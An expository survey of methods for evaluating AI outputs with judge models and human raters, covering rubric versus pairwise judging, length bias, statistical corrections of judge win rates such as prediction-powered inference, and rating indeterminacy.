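Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare models' deliverables with the experts'. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few, the margin of error is about 16 points. (They grouped wins with ties, so the figure isn't comparable with the 66% for OpenAI's grader either.)

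GDPval's experts worked without AI, so Zeinali and colleagues also compared models' work with deliverables that experts had produced using AI. The open model GLM 5.2 matched or beat these only about half as often as it did the unaided experts' work. If their judge is roughly right, a model can equal an unaided professional and still be well behind the many professionals who now use AI.

### Comparing answers or scoring them against a rubric

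A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, against which a judge scores one answer at a time. Teachers have long used rubrics, and their obvious advantage over a bare preference is that anyone can see where an answer lost points. It is less clear that rubrics measure overall quality better.

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 legal tasks from a collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, such as precision, completeness and nuance. They generated 50 versions at each level for each task. Because the instructions set the intended order of quality, the researchers could test which method recovered it without using either method to define quality.

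Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs, but not both. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, or about 17 scores for each answer and 17 comparisons for each pair.

| | Direct comparison | Rubric |
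|---|---|---|
| Higher level came out ahead, single judgments | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order, pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| GPT-5.4's correlation with the lawyers | 0.375 | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the lawyers | 0.611 | 0.242 |

Comparisons did better and took less than half the time. The correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single judgment, because pooling 17 lawyers magnifies a small advantage. If each of 17 independent judgments is right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each judgment is right 54.2% of the time.

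The last two rows show how closely each judge model's ordering of the three levels matched the lawyers' ordering by the same method. GPT-5.4 agreed more with the lawyers when both made comparisons than when both used rubrics, but neither correlation is high. Low agreement on rubrics is expected because the lawyers' rubric scores barely follow any order. The rubrics also deduct points for faults such as invented facts, and GPT-5.4 deducted so many that the higher-level answer came out ahead only 42.7% of the time. Ignoring the deductions raised this figure considerably. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was closer to the lawyers on both methods. This is weak evidence that it is the better judge, because with only three levels to rank in each task, one swapped pair changes a correlation a lot.

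The rubrics failed partly because the answers were too similar on the listed points. Two answers from different levels received the same score on about three quarters of the criteria. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as strategic judgment, that are hard to list in advance. They also acknowledge that improved rubrics might have done better.

### How much of the advantage was length?

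In 99.3% of the comparisons, the higher-level answer was also longer. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers for another 300 judgments. They kept each excellent answer and generated a longer version of the weaker one, roughly reversing the difference in length. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

To separate the two influences, the researchers assumed that length helps the longer answer equally in both cases. If Q is the advantage from quality and L the advantage from length,

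before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 13.3 points, and their average minus 50% gives Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage. If both answers were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time.

The 57% is not much better than the rubrics' 54.2%, and the two aren't strictly comparable because the 57% comes from fewer lawyers and excludes comparisons between good and intermediate answers. Length could also affect rubric scores, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, but nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. The weaker answers may have improved when Claude made them longer. Still, JudgmentBench is much better evidence that comparisons are quick than that they detect legal quality.

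The most experienced lawyers agreed with the intended order least. Those with at least 20 years of practice preferred the higher-level answer in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with seven years or less did so in about 74%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers care less about length, or that asking Claude for an "excellent" answer doesn't produce what they would call excellent.

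### Criteria that experts hardly ever dispute

MKA, a test built by Singh, Yogin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives very different results for rubrics. Its 200 professional tasks depend on reading drawings, maps, scans and other images. An expert wrote each task and its rubric, and a second expert in the same profession reviewed both. The rubrics have 71 criteria on average, weighted from 1 to 5.

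The researchers had three experts mark one deliverable for each of 50 tasks, passing or failing it on every criterion. By GDPval's agreement formula, the experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time, and the automatic grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. Chance agreement was 57.6%, so the grader's kappa was 0.91, higher than that of any judge model on MT-Bench.

MKA used the same formula as GDPval, but its experts had a much easier task. A GDPval grader decides which of two reports is better overall, whereas an MKA grader checks, for example, whether a calculated value falls within a stated tolerance or a table has the required column. Singh, Yogin and colleagues say they expected near-unanimity from objective, factual checks.

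They also left out the criteria with weights of 1 and 2, nearly half of the total. These include minor formatting checks, on which agreement may be lower. But they also removed some redundant checks that good deliverables had passed, and those would probably have raised agreement. Neither choice is likely to explain much of the 29-point difference from GDPval.

The automatic grader wrongly passed 2.4% of the criteria and wrongly failed 1.4%, so its errors would raise a deliverable's score by only about 1 point on average. It is useful because a developer can run it after every round of training, which would be impractical with experts who need an hour per comparison.

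However, the rubric's author and a reviewer in MKA still have to decide, before grading starts, what a good report should contain and how much each part should count. The 99.8% measures whether experts apply the finished rubric in the same way, not whether three experts would have written the same rubric. They might well have disagreed about what to include and how to weight it as often as GDPval's graders disagreed. Developers could test this by having two experts write separate rubrics for the same task and checking whether both rubrics produce the same ranking of a set of deliverables.

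Removing contested criteria from a rubric can also raise agreement, even if no expert changes their mind. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and experts agree 99% of the time on eight of them and 60% of the time on the other two, whether the advice is sound and whether the tone is right. Average agreement is about 91%. Deleting those two raises it to 99%, but the rubric no longer covers what may matter most to the client.

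OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), by Arora, Wei and colleagues, scores models on 5,000 conversations about health, using 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. A smaller version, HealthBench Consensus, covers only 34 kinds of behaviour that physicians agreed were important. The smaller version is the safer measure for questions such as whether a model sends someone with an emergency to hospital. It is less suited to questions on which good doctors differ, such as how much detail to give a worried patient, because requiring consensus tends to exclude such questions.

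A test by Singh, Yogin and colleagues may show what a rubric can miss on GDPval. They took away Gemini 4 Carbon's tool for viewing images, so it could not look at the pages it produced. Its rubric score hardly changed (88.2% without the tool and 88.1% with it). They concluded that most of the information needed for GDPval's tasks is in machine-readable text. But GPT-5's win rate with experts had risen when it was told to inspect its pages, so the rubrics may also give too little weight to appearance. The two models are a year apart, though, and Gemini may have learned to lay out pages without looking at them. A blind comparison by experts of Gemini's work with and without the tool would show whether the rubric had missed a difference.

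In preference tuning, rubrics work best for whatever the developer can specify in advance, such as correct figures and required sections. Comparisons can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list, but they also reflect length and polish. If a tuned model wins more comparisons while its rubric score stays the same, the developer should find out whether judges are responding to style or to something useful that the rubric omits. Yang and colleagues suggest giving judges the rubric as a guide while they compare outputs.

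### Judging research proposals

Some expert judgments are hard to reduce to a checklist. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models, given two AI safety research proposals, can tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. Nobody had carried out the proposed projects, so the researchers' opinions were the only standard.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To check a researcher's preferences, Baig and colleagues compared them with those of the other pair, who had discussed the same question separately.

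Before the discussions, researchers agreed on 53% of the pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement was 68% among preferences that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion, and about 80% when the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

The discussion transcripts help explain the low starting point. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one was unaware of relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both problems. Other differences can persist however carefully the researchers read. In 23% of the disagreements, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

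The final test has 92 pairs, all chosen for strong confidence and a wide gap in scores. Baig and colleagues call this a high-agreement benchmark and estimate that other researchers match its labels 77% of the time. Without the selection, agreement would have been close to 50%. Selecting clear cases makes sense, because a test on which experts agree no more than chance can't distinguish a good judge from a bad one. But a perfect score would show only that a model can tell proposals apart when a researcher finds the difference obvious.

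The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 points, and probably wider because some proposals appear in up to ten pairs. Fable 5 therefore barely beat chance, and no other model clearly did. The gap between 60% and 77% is fairly unlikely to be due to luck.

One cause was that models gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to. Hiding the question improved the models' results by 17 points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Some seem to have learned shortcuts from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher likes.

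The weakest model matched about 41% of the labels. With 92 pairs, random guessing could produce a score that low. A score well below 41% would suggest that the model's choices consistently depend on something researchers don't value, such as a close fit to the question. If a developer used any of the tested models except Fable 5 to choose between research proposals, the verdicts would probably have little relation to what experienced researchers prefer, even on the pairs those researchers found easiest.

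## Correcting a judge model's win rate with a few human labels

A judge model is fast but makes systematic errors, while people are slow and expensive. Developers can combine the two by having the model judge every comparison, having people judge a small random sample of them, and using that sample to correct the model's win rate.

Suppose a developer has tuned model B and wants to know whether people prefer the result, model A. A judge model compares their answers to 5,000 prompts and picks A 60% of the time. The margin of error is only 1.4 points, so A's lead looks secure. People then judge 200 of the comparisons, chosen at random. (To keep the example simple, nobody declares a tie.)

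| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pick A | 92 | 16 | 108 |
| People pick B | 30 | 62 | 92 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

On these 200 comparisons, people preferred A 54% of the time and the judge preferred it 61% of the time. They agreed on 154, or 77%.

### How judge errors shift a win rate

A judge can be better at recognising one model's wins than the other's. Suppose the developer had also checked this judge after the previous round of tuning. It matched people on 85% of the new model's wins and 75% of the old model's. If people had liked the two models equally, the judge would have given the new one 85% of its own half and 25% of the other half:

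0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 55%

In general, if w is the win rate according to people, a is the judge's match rate on A's wins and b its match rate on B's wins,

judge's win rate = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − b)

With match rates of 85% and 75%, the judge's win rate is correct only when the true win rate is 62.5%. It is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when the true rate is above it. It also understates changes, because a 10-point rise in the true win rate raises the judge's win rate by only 6 points.

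Overall agreement is a poor measure of this bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) points out that a judge with 85% agreement can misstate a win rate by up to 15 points in either direction if all its errors favour the same side. The judge could therefore rank two models in the wrong order even when they are almost 30 points apart.

### Working backwards from the error rates

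Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve the equation for w:

w = (judge's win rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the developer's evaluation, a is 92/108, or 85.2%, and b is 62/92, or 67.4%. The corrected win rate is 0.274 / 0.526, or 52%.

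The correction has its own uncertainty, because the developer knows a and b only from 108 and 92 labels. If p is the judge's win rate, the variance of the corrected win rate is

variance = [p(1 − p)/5000 + w² × a(1 − a)/108 + (1 − w)² × b(1 − b)/92] / (a + b − 1)²

The first term is tiny because there are 5,000 comparisons. The other two come from the labels, and dividing by (a + b − 1)² makes all three larger. If the judge guesses at random, a + b − 1 is zero and the formula is undefined. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary match and one imaginary mismatch to each group of labels, which makes the interval more accurate in small samples. For the developer, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 63%, which includes 50%, so A's lead is no longer secure.

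Lee and colleagues recommend reporting the corrected win rate with this interval. They also suggest starting with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to see whether errors on wins or on losses add more uncertainty, then collecting more labels of that kind. This is awkward for preferences, since the developer doesn't know which answer people will prefer until they have judged the pair.

In a test on older Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the method removed most of the bias for all six. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. In a separate comparison of seven judges, none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a simple count of the same number of human votes. Even in the most favourable case, with evenly matched models and equal match rates, the formula gives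 an advantage only if the judge matches people more than 85.4% of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a more general correction for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. Applied to a judge, it takes the judge's average over all the comparisons and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

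estimate = 60% + (54% − 61%) = 53%

The judge's win rate for A was 7 points too high on the sample, so the developer assumes that it was about 7 points too high overall. This correction requires no separate error rates, and a tie can count as ½. It makes no assumption about how the judge works, but the labelled comparisons must be a random sample of the ones being evaluated. If the developer had asked people to label only the hardest pairs, the correction could be badly wrong.

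The variance has two parts:

variance = variance of (human − judge) / 200 + variance of judge / 5000

The difference between the human and judge verdicts is 0 in 154 comparisons, +1 in 16 and −1 in 30, which gives a variance of 0.225. The variance of the human verdicts alone is 0.248. The correction therefore reduces the margin of error only slightly, from 6.9 points with human labels alone to 6.7. For closely matched models, the variance of the difference is roughly the share of comparisons on which people and the judge disagree. The method therefore saves labels only if the judge agrees with people more than about 75% of the time. With a worse judge, the human labels alone give a more precise estimate.

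*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight:

estimate = 54% + weight × (60% − 61%)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track people's, and here it is 0.53. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that Rogan and Gladen's formula also fits this pattern, with a weight of 1 / (a + b − 1). In the example that weight is 1.9, far above the best weight, which is why the formula's interval is so wide.

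| Method | Weight on the judge | Win rate for A | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | – | 60% | 1.4 points |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 54% | 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.53 | 53.5% | 5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, original | 1 | 53% | 6.7 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | 1.9 | 52% | 11 points |

The four estimates that use human labels are close together, and none of them rules out that people like the models equally. Running the judge on an unlimited number of prompts would reduce the smallest margin of error only from 5.9 points to 5.8, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having just 200 human labels.

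The intervals seem trustworthy on real data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) checked tests corrected by prediction-powered inference on four collections of judgments, including arena votes, and found that the tests kept false positives at the intended rate. All these methods treat the human label as correct, but Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that many items have no single correct label.

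### Why the savings rarely exceed a factor of two

The value of a judge depends on r, the correlation between its verdicts and people's. With the best weight and unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − r²)

labels without the judge. In the example, r² is 0.29 and the factor is 1.4, so the 200 labels are worth about 280.

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better than this if the scores are binary, the labels are a random sample and the method uses only the scores, ignoring the content of the prompts. They also proved that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. Using the judge can then at best halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it gives. This limit applies, for example, if a new model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the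 judge only 85%. If the judge made half as many mistakes as the model, it could reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four.

Dorner and colleagues include side-by-side comparisons in their framework, with the win rate as the model's score. But the condition for their theorem rarely holds when a developer compares two versions of a model. Here, the judge agrees with people 77% of the time, well above A's win rate of about 54%, so the theorem sets no limit. It would apply if, for example, a judge with 85% agreement measured a 90% win rate.

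Disagreement between people sets a similar limit. If one randomly chosen person labels each comparison, no judge can predict that person's individual taste. Even an ideal judge's r² therefore can't exceed the correlation between two people's verdicts on the same pair, which equals their kappa. A kappa of 0.45, roughly that of InstructGPT's labellers, would limit the factor to 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. Asking several people about each comparison would raise the correlation but use more labels.

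Results on real data are consistent with this. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, the best possible factor stayed below two for all six models, though it came close for some. On MMLU it exceeded two only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a firm verdict helped somewhat. Larger factors are realistic where people rarely disagree. MKA's automatic grader had a kappa of 0.91 with experts on factual criteria, which would correspond to a factor of roughly six.

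### Why old error rates may not fit a new model

Rogan and Gladen's formula stays unbiased even if the labelled comparisons contain a different share of wins from the ones being evaluated, provided the judge's match rates are the same in both. This advantage could justify its wide interval. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true win rate was 50% in the evaluation and between 25% and 75% in the labelled set, and only this formula stayed unbiased throughout. A developer might therefore measure a judge's match rates once and reuse them for every later model without collecting new labels.

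In the example, reusing the 85% and 75% from the previous round would give (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.60, or 58%. The new labels gave 52%, because the judge now matches people on only 67% of the old model's wins. The drop could be due to chance, because the new figure is based on only 92 labels. But such a drop is expected if tuning adds length or formatting that the judge overrates, especially if the same judge supplied the training preferences.

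Fiedler tested the reuse of error rates on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose answer key shows which model is better. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
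| *PPI++*, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The uncorrected judges wrongly put Qwen ahead of Gemma, and the correction with shared error rates made the mistake much worse. All four estimates had confidence intervals that excluded zero, so they looked like firm evidence for Qwen. Both judges were far better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For Mistral Large, a + b − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, little better than guessing. *PPI++* correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated its lead. Its estimates for the two judges may reflect the same unlucky draw of labels, so they aren't two independent failures.

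On maths, the two models were nearly equal, and the difference between them in each judge's a + b − 1 could be chance. The formula with shared error rates still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero, while *PPI++* put it within a point of Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's match rates separately for each model, with intervals, and saying whether the models shared a labelled set. But the maths result shows that sharing error rates can mislead even when the match rates are similar, if the models are close in quality, as versions from before and after a round of tuning usually are. A developer who can collect 200 labels should use them on the new pair of models.

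### Estimating judge reliability without labels

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, try to do without human labels altogether. They use several judges and extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each judge a reliability g:

P(judge prefers model 1 to model 2) = σ(g × (u − v))

Here u and v are the two models' scores, and g is the judge's reliability. If the first model's score is higher by 1, a judge with a g of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, and a judge with a g of 0.5 prefers it only 62% of the time. The method fits the scores and reliabilities together. Judges whose choices look random get a g near zero and hardly affect the ranking.

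With ten judges on Chatbot Arena data, this raised the correlation with the human-vote ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first. The researchers present this move as a correction, but GPT-4 led Claude-v1 by only 0.003, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.2. In simulations where judges differed in reliability, the new intervals stayed accurate, while ordinary Bradley-Terry intervals missed the true scores more often as the data grew because they narrowed around a biased estimate.

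The method assumes that each judge has the same reliability on every kind of task, and that the judges' errors are independent once the scores and reliabilities are known. The second assumption is doubtful, given how many errors the judges in Kohli's panel shared. A judge's reliability measures how consistently the judge follows the ranking inferred from all the judges, which may differ from the ranking people would choose. If most of the judges prefer long answers, a judge with a strong preference for length can look especially reliable.

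The developer in the example would gain little from this method. With only two models, any set of win rates above 50% fits the formula perfectly, regardless of which model people prefer. The method would just average the judges' verdicts, so any bias they share would remain.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that more comparisons can't solve this problem for a judge that likes elaborate answers. Suppose such an answer scores 3 in the judge's comparisons. Its quality may be 3, or its quality may be 2 and the judge may add 1 for style. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts if each answer has its own quality score and a fixed style. The usual statistical corrections choose between them by assuming that style and quality are unrelated, so they can remove real quality from the score, as length control can.

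One solution is to write the same content in a plain and an elaborate style and have the judge compare each version with other answers. Because the quality is the same, any difference in the results measures the judge's bias toward one style. The other solution is to collect trusted labels. In the researchers' tests, ten or more labelled answers were enough to decide whether a correction for style would help. They made 6,000 such decisions and never approved a harmful correction, though they estimate that the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

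## Choosing a judge when several ratings are reasonable

Human labels are harder to rely on when an item has more than one reasonable rating, a condition known as rating indeterminacy. A developer who picks a judge by how often it matches a single label on such items may choose one that rates those items less well than other judges do.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how much damage this does and how to avoid it. Their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, is the final version of their work on validating judges without gold labels. They mostly considered judges that rate one answer at a time, for example as toxic or not toxic, but their argument also applies to side-by-side comparisons.

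### What a gold label leaves out

To validate a judge, evaluators usually ask several people to rate each item, take the majority rating as the gold label, and calculate how often the judge matches it. Some report kappa instead of raw agreement. Either way, the judge gets no credit for a rating that most people would have accepted but did not choose.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot they plan to leave a steady job and write poetry, and the chatbot replies, "Good luck with that." A rater has to decide whether the reply is rude. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes between ambiguity, where the rater lacks context, and vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. The reply is ambiguous because it could be sincere or sarcastic, and "rude" is vague because the rater may not know how cold a reply has to be to count as rude.

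Forced-choice instructions tell the rater to select the one option that fits best. Raters can instead be asked for a response set, which contains every option that could reasonably apply. The table shows how 100 raters might answer under each type of instruction.

| Response set | Raters | Forced choice, if undecided raters pick No | Forced choice, if undecided raters pick Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
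| Only Yes | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Only No | 20 | No | No |
| Both | 40 | No | Yes |
| Result | | No wins 60 to 40 | Yes wins 80 to 20 |

The gold label is No if the 40 undecided raters pick No and Yes if they pick Yes, even though everyone's opinion of the reply is the same in both cases. The label can therefore be No when 80 raters find Yes reasonable and only 60 find No reasonable. Raters might lean towards No because they hesitate to call something rude without clear evidence, or towards Yes because they think their job is to catch rudeness.

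Forcing raters to choose can also change which answer wins. Suppose 40 of 100 people think only the long answer to a question could reasonably be called better, 20 think only the short one could, and 40 think either could. If these last 40 have to choose and all pick the short answer, the long answer's win rate is 40%. If they all declare a tie instead, which counts as half a win, it is 60%.

### How the better judge can lose

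Suppose a developer has two candidate judges and runs each many times on the chatbot's reply, with both kinds of instructions. Judge X finds the same ratings reasonable as people do, in the same proportions, but picks Yes whenever it finds both reasonable. Judge Y never finds both ratings reasonable, and accepts only Yes in 40% of runs and only No in the other 60%.

| | People | Judge X | Judge Y |
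|---|---|---|---|
| Picks Yes when forced to choose | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Finds Yes reasonable | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Finds No reasonable | 60% | 60% | 60% |

X is the judge that interprets the reply as people do, but the usual method rates Y higher because Y's most common answer, No, matches the gold label. Comparing the full distribution of forced choices also favors Y, since its split of 40 to 60 is the same as people's.

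Guerdan and colleagues therefore compare the response sets. For each option, they square the difference between the share of people who find it reasonable and the share of the judge's runs that do, then add up the squares. X scores 0, which is perfect, and Y scores (0.8 − 0.4)² + (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The judge's overall error is the average of these scores over all the items.

The difference between X and Y matters when the developer uses the judge to filter replies. Suppose the developer wants to block a reply if at least half of people could reasonably find it rude. For this reply, 80% of people's response sets include "rude", so a filter using X would correctly block it, but one using Y would let it through.

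The developer has to choose the threshold. A company making a chatbot for children might block a reply if even a fifth of people could find it rude, while one making a tool for comedy writers might block it only if nearly everyone could. Forced choice leaves this decision to the raters, who may each make it differently without telling anyone. A threshold is also applied to an average over all the raters, so it can still hide groups with different preferences.

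### Separating error, forced choice and real differences

Guerdan and colleagues built a statistical model of how a rater arrives at an answer. Each rater has a stable response set, which contains the options that the rater would consistently endorse when taking care. Differences between people's stable response sets are real differences of interpretation. Rater error can then add or remove an option, so the set that the rater reports may differ from the stable one. Finally, forced choice reduces the reported set to a single answer. In symbols,

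forced answers = F × E × stable response sets

Here E is a table of the probabilities that error turns one set into another, and F is a table of the probabilities that a rater who reports a given set picks each option. In the example, the stable sets are 40% only Yes, 20% only No and 40% both, and under F, every rater who reports both picks No.

Suppose one in ten of the raters who would otherwise report both answers misses the sarcastic reading and reports only No. Then 40% of raters report only Yes, 24% only No and 36% both, and the share who find Yes reasonable falls from 80% to 76%. The forced answers are still 40% Yes and 60% No, because the raters who missed the sarcasm would have picked No anyway. Forced-choice data alone would not show the error or that some raters find both answers reasonable.

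If 40% of people pick Yes and 60% pick No when forced to choose, the share who find Yes reasonable could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. It is 40% if none of those who picked No would have accepted Yes, and 100% if all of them would have. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, even without rater error, forced answers determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every rater has exactly one acceptable option. Adding forced-choice raters would make the estimate of the split more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

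For simplicity, the model assumes that raters who report the same set of reasonable ratings for an item choose from it with the same probabilities. This would be wrong if, for example, among raters who found both Yes and No reasonable, older ones usually picked Yes and younger ones usually picked No. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may not be this uniform.

### How much worse was the conventional choice?

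The researchers tested their method on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. The tasks covered toxic comments, whether one sentence follows from another, and the quality of summaries and chatbot replies. The existing human ratings were all forced choices, and most tasks had between three and 100 per item. Each judge rated a sample of 200 items from each task, ten times with forced-choice instructions and ten times with response-set instructions.

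Because nobody had collected response sets from people, the researchers had to construct them. They used a parameter β, which is the share of raters who would also have accepted the positive rating (such as "toxic") among those who picked a negative one. For a question with two options,

share who find Yes reasonable = share who picked Yes + β × share who picked No

In the example of the rude reply, β is 40/60, or about 0.67, and the formula gives 0.40 + 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.80. The researchers could estimate β for the judges because the judges had answered in both formats. It varied a lot, ranging from 0.10 to 0.53 when the judges rated the fluency of summaries. The researchers then tried a similar range of values for people.

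The researchers chose the best judge by each measure of agreement and tested it on two practical jobs. One was deciding which outputs to block, and the other was estimating what share of outputs has some property, which includes estimating a win rate. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. Luke Guerdan's guide to the study's code gives an example in which the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth by forced choice.

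On some tasks, the conventional method did no harm. For one collection of sentence pairs, the judge with the highest kappa also gave the most accurate estimates. On the fluency of summaries, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people's forced choices best by one measure, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet best estimated how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. The two criteria favored different judges even with β set to zero for people, because the judges still identified several ratings as reasonable.

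The 31% is the maximum loss, not a typical one, and it depends on response sets that the researchers constructed rather than collected from people. The main version of the new method also had an advantage because it used the same β that the researchers had used to construct those sets. A version that estimated β from a small sample did almost as well, but that sample was also simulated. The judges' large differences in β are the best-supported result because they come from the models' actual answers. If models differ this much from one another, at least some of them must also differ from people.

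None of the 11 tasks involved choosing the better of two chatbot answers, so the size of the loss in preference tuning is unknown. It could be large, since raters often have to choose between two answers that are both good.

### Collecting better ratings

The simplest remedy is to write the task so that raters never have to choose between reasonable ratings. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding a Maybe option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. For a side-by-side comparison, it means telling raters to declare a tie whenever either choice would be reasonable. Telling them to declare a tie only if the answers are equally good isn't enough. When the better answer depends on what the user wanted, raters may not consider the two equally good and may still pick one arbitrarily.

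Fully specifying the rating task can also save money. In simulations with 50 artificial judges, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting one rating per item on a fully specified task led to as good a choice of judge as collecting three on an underspecified one.

A Maybe or a tie is harder to define when there are many options, so the researchers recommend collecting response sets from people and judges and comparing them by squared error. Asking a judge for a response set costs no more than asking it for one option, though running both formats doubles the number of calls. For people, the effort depends on the task. lguerdan's guide suggests that response sets may be easier than forced choice with only two or three options, because raters don't have to choose between reasonable options. With many options, raters have to consider each one separately, which probably takes longer.

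Long scales also make estimation harder. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, far too many to estimate from a handful of ratings per item. Guerdan and colleagues had eight ratings for each summary, so they reduced the five points to two categories, counting 4 and 5 as positive. They also warn that one to three ratings per item are too few to show how indeterminate an item is, whichever measure the developer uses.

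### When only forced choices exist

Most developers already have forced-choice ratings and don't want to discard them. They can keep using them if they estimate β by asking raters to answer about 100 items in both formats. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are No when forced, and 40 of those 60 raters also mark Yes as reasonable. That gives an estimate for β of 67%, with a margin of error of 12 points. If 40% of raters choose Yes and 60% choose No on a forced-choice item, the estimated share who find Yes reasonable is then 80%, with a margin of error of 7 points.

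That is accurate enough for many purposes, but it assumes that β is the same for every item in the task. A rater who picks "not rude" for a plain thank-you will almost never accept "rude" as well, while a rater who picks it for a possibly sarcastic remark often will. Applying an average β to both would overstate the first item's chance of being rude and understate the second's. Collecting the 100 pairs mostly from contested items would improve the estimate for those items but worsen it for the rest.

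A developer who can't collect new ratings can test how much the missing information matters by trying a range of values for β and checking whether the same judge comes out best each time. For the rude reply, the share who find Yes reasonable rises above one half once β exceeds 1/6. If the developer thinks that more than one in six of the people who picked No would probably also have accepted Yes, the reply should count as rude at a threshold of 50%. If different values of β favour different judges, the developer can't choose between them using the forced-choice data alone.

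The last resort is to compare the judge's forced choices with people's as distributions, without reducing them to a majority. Guerdan and colleagues found that the best of these measures was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from people to the judge:

KL divergence = sum over the options of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of people who chose an option and q is the share of the judge's runs that chose it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match, and it grows quickly when the judge almost never picks an option that many people chose. In the experiments, choosing judges by this divergence worked nearly as well as using response sets until β for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Measures based on the majority rating did worse even at small values of β.

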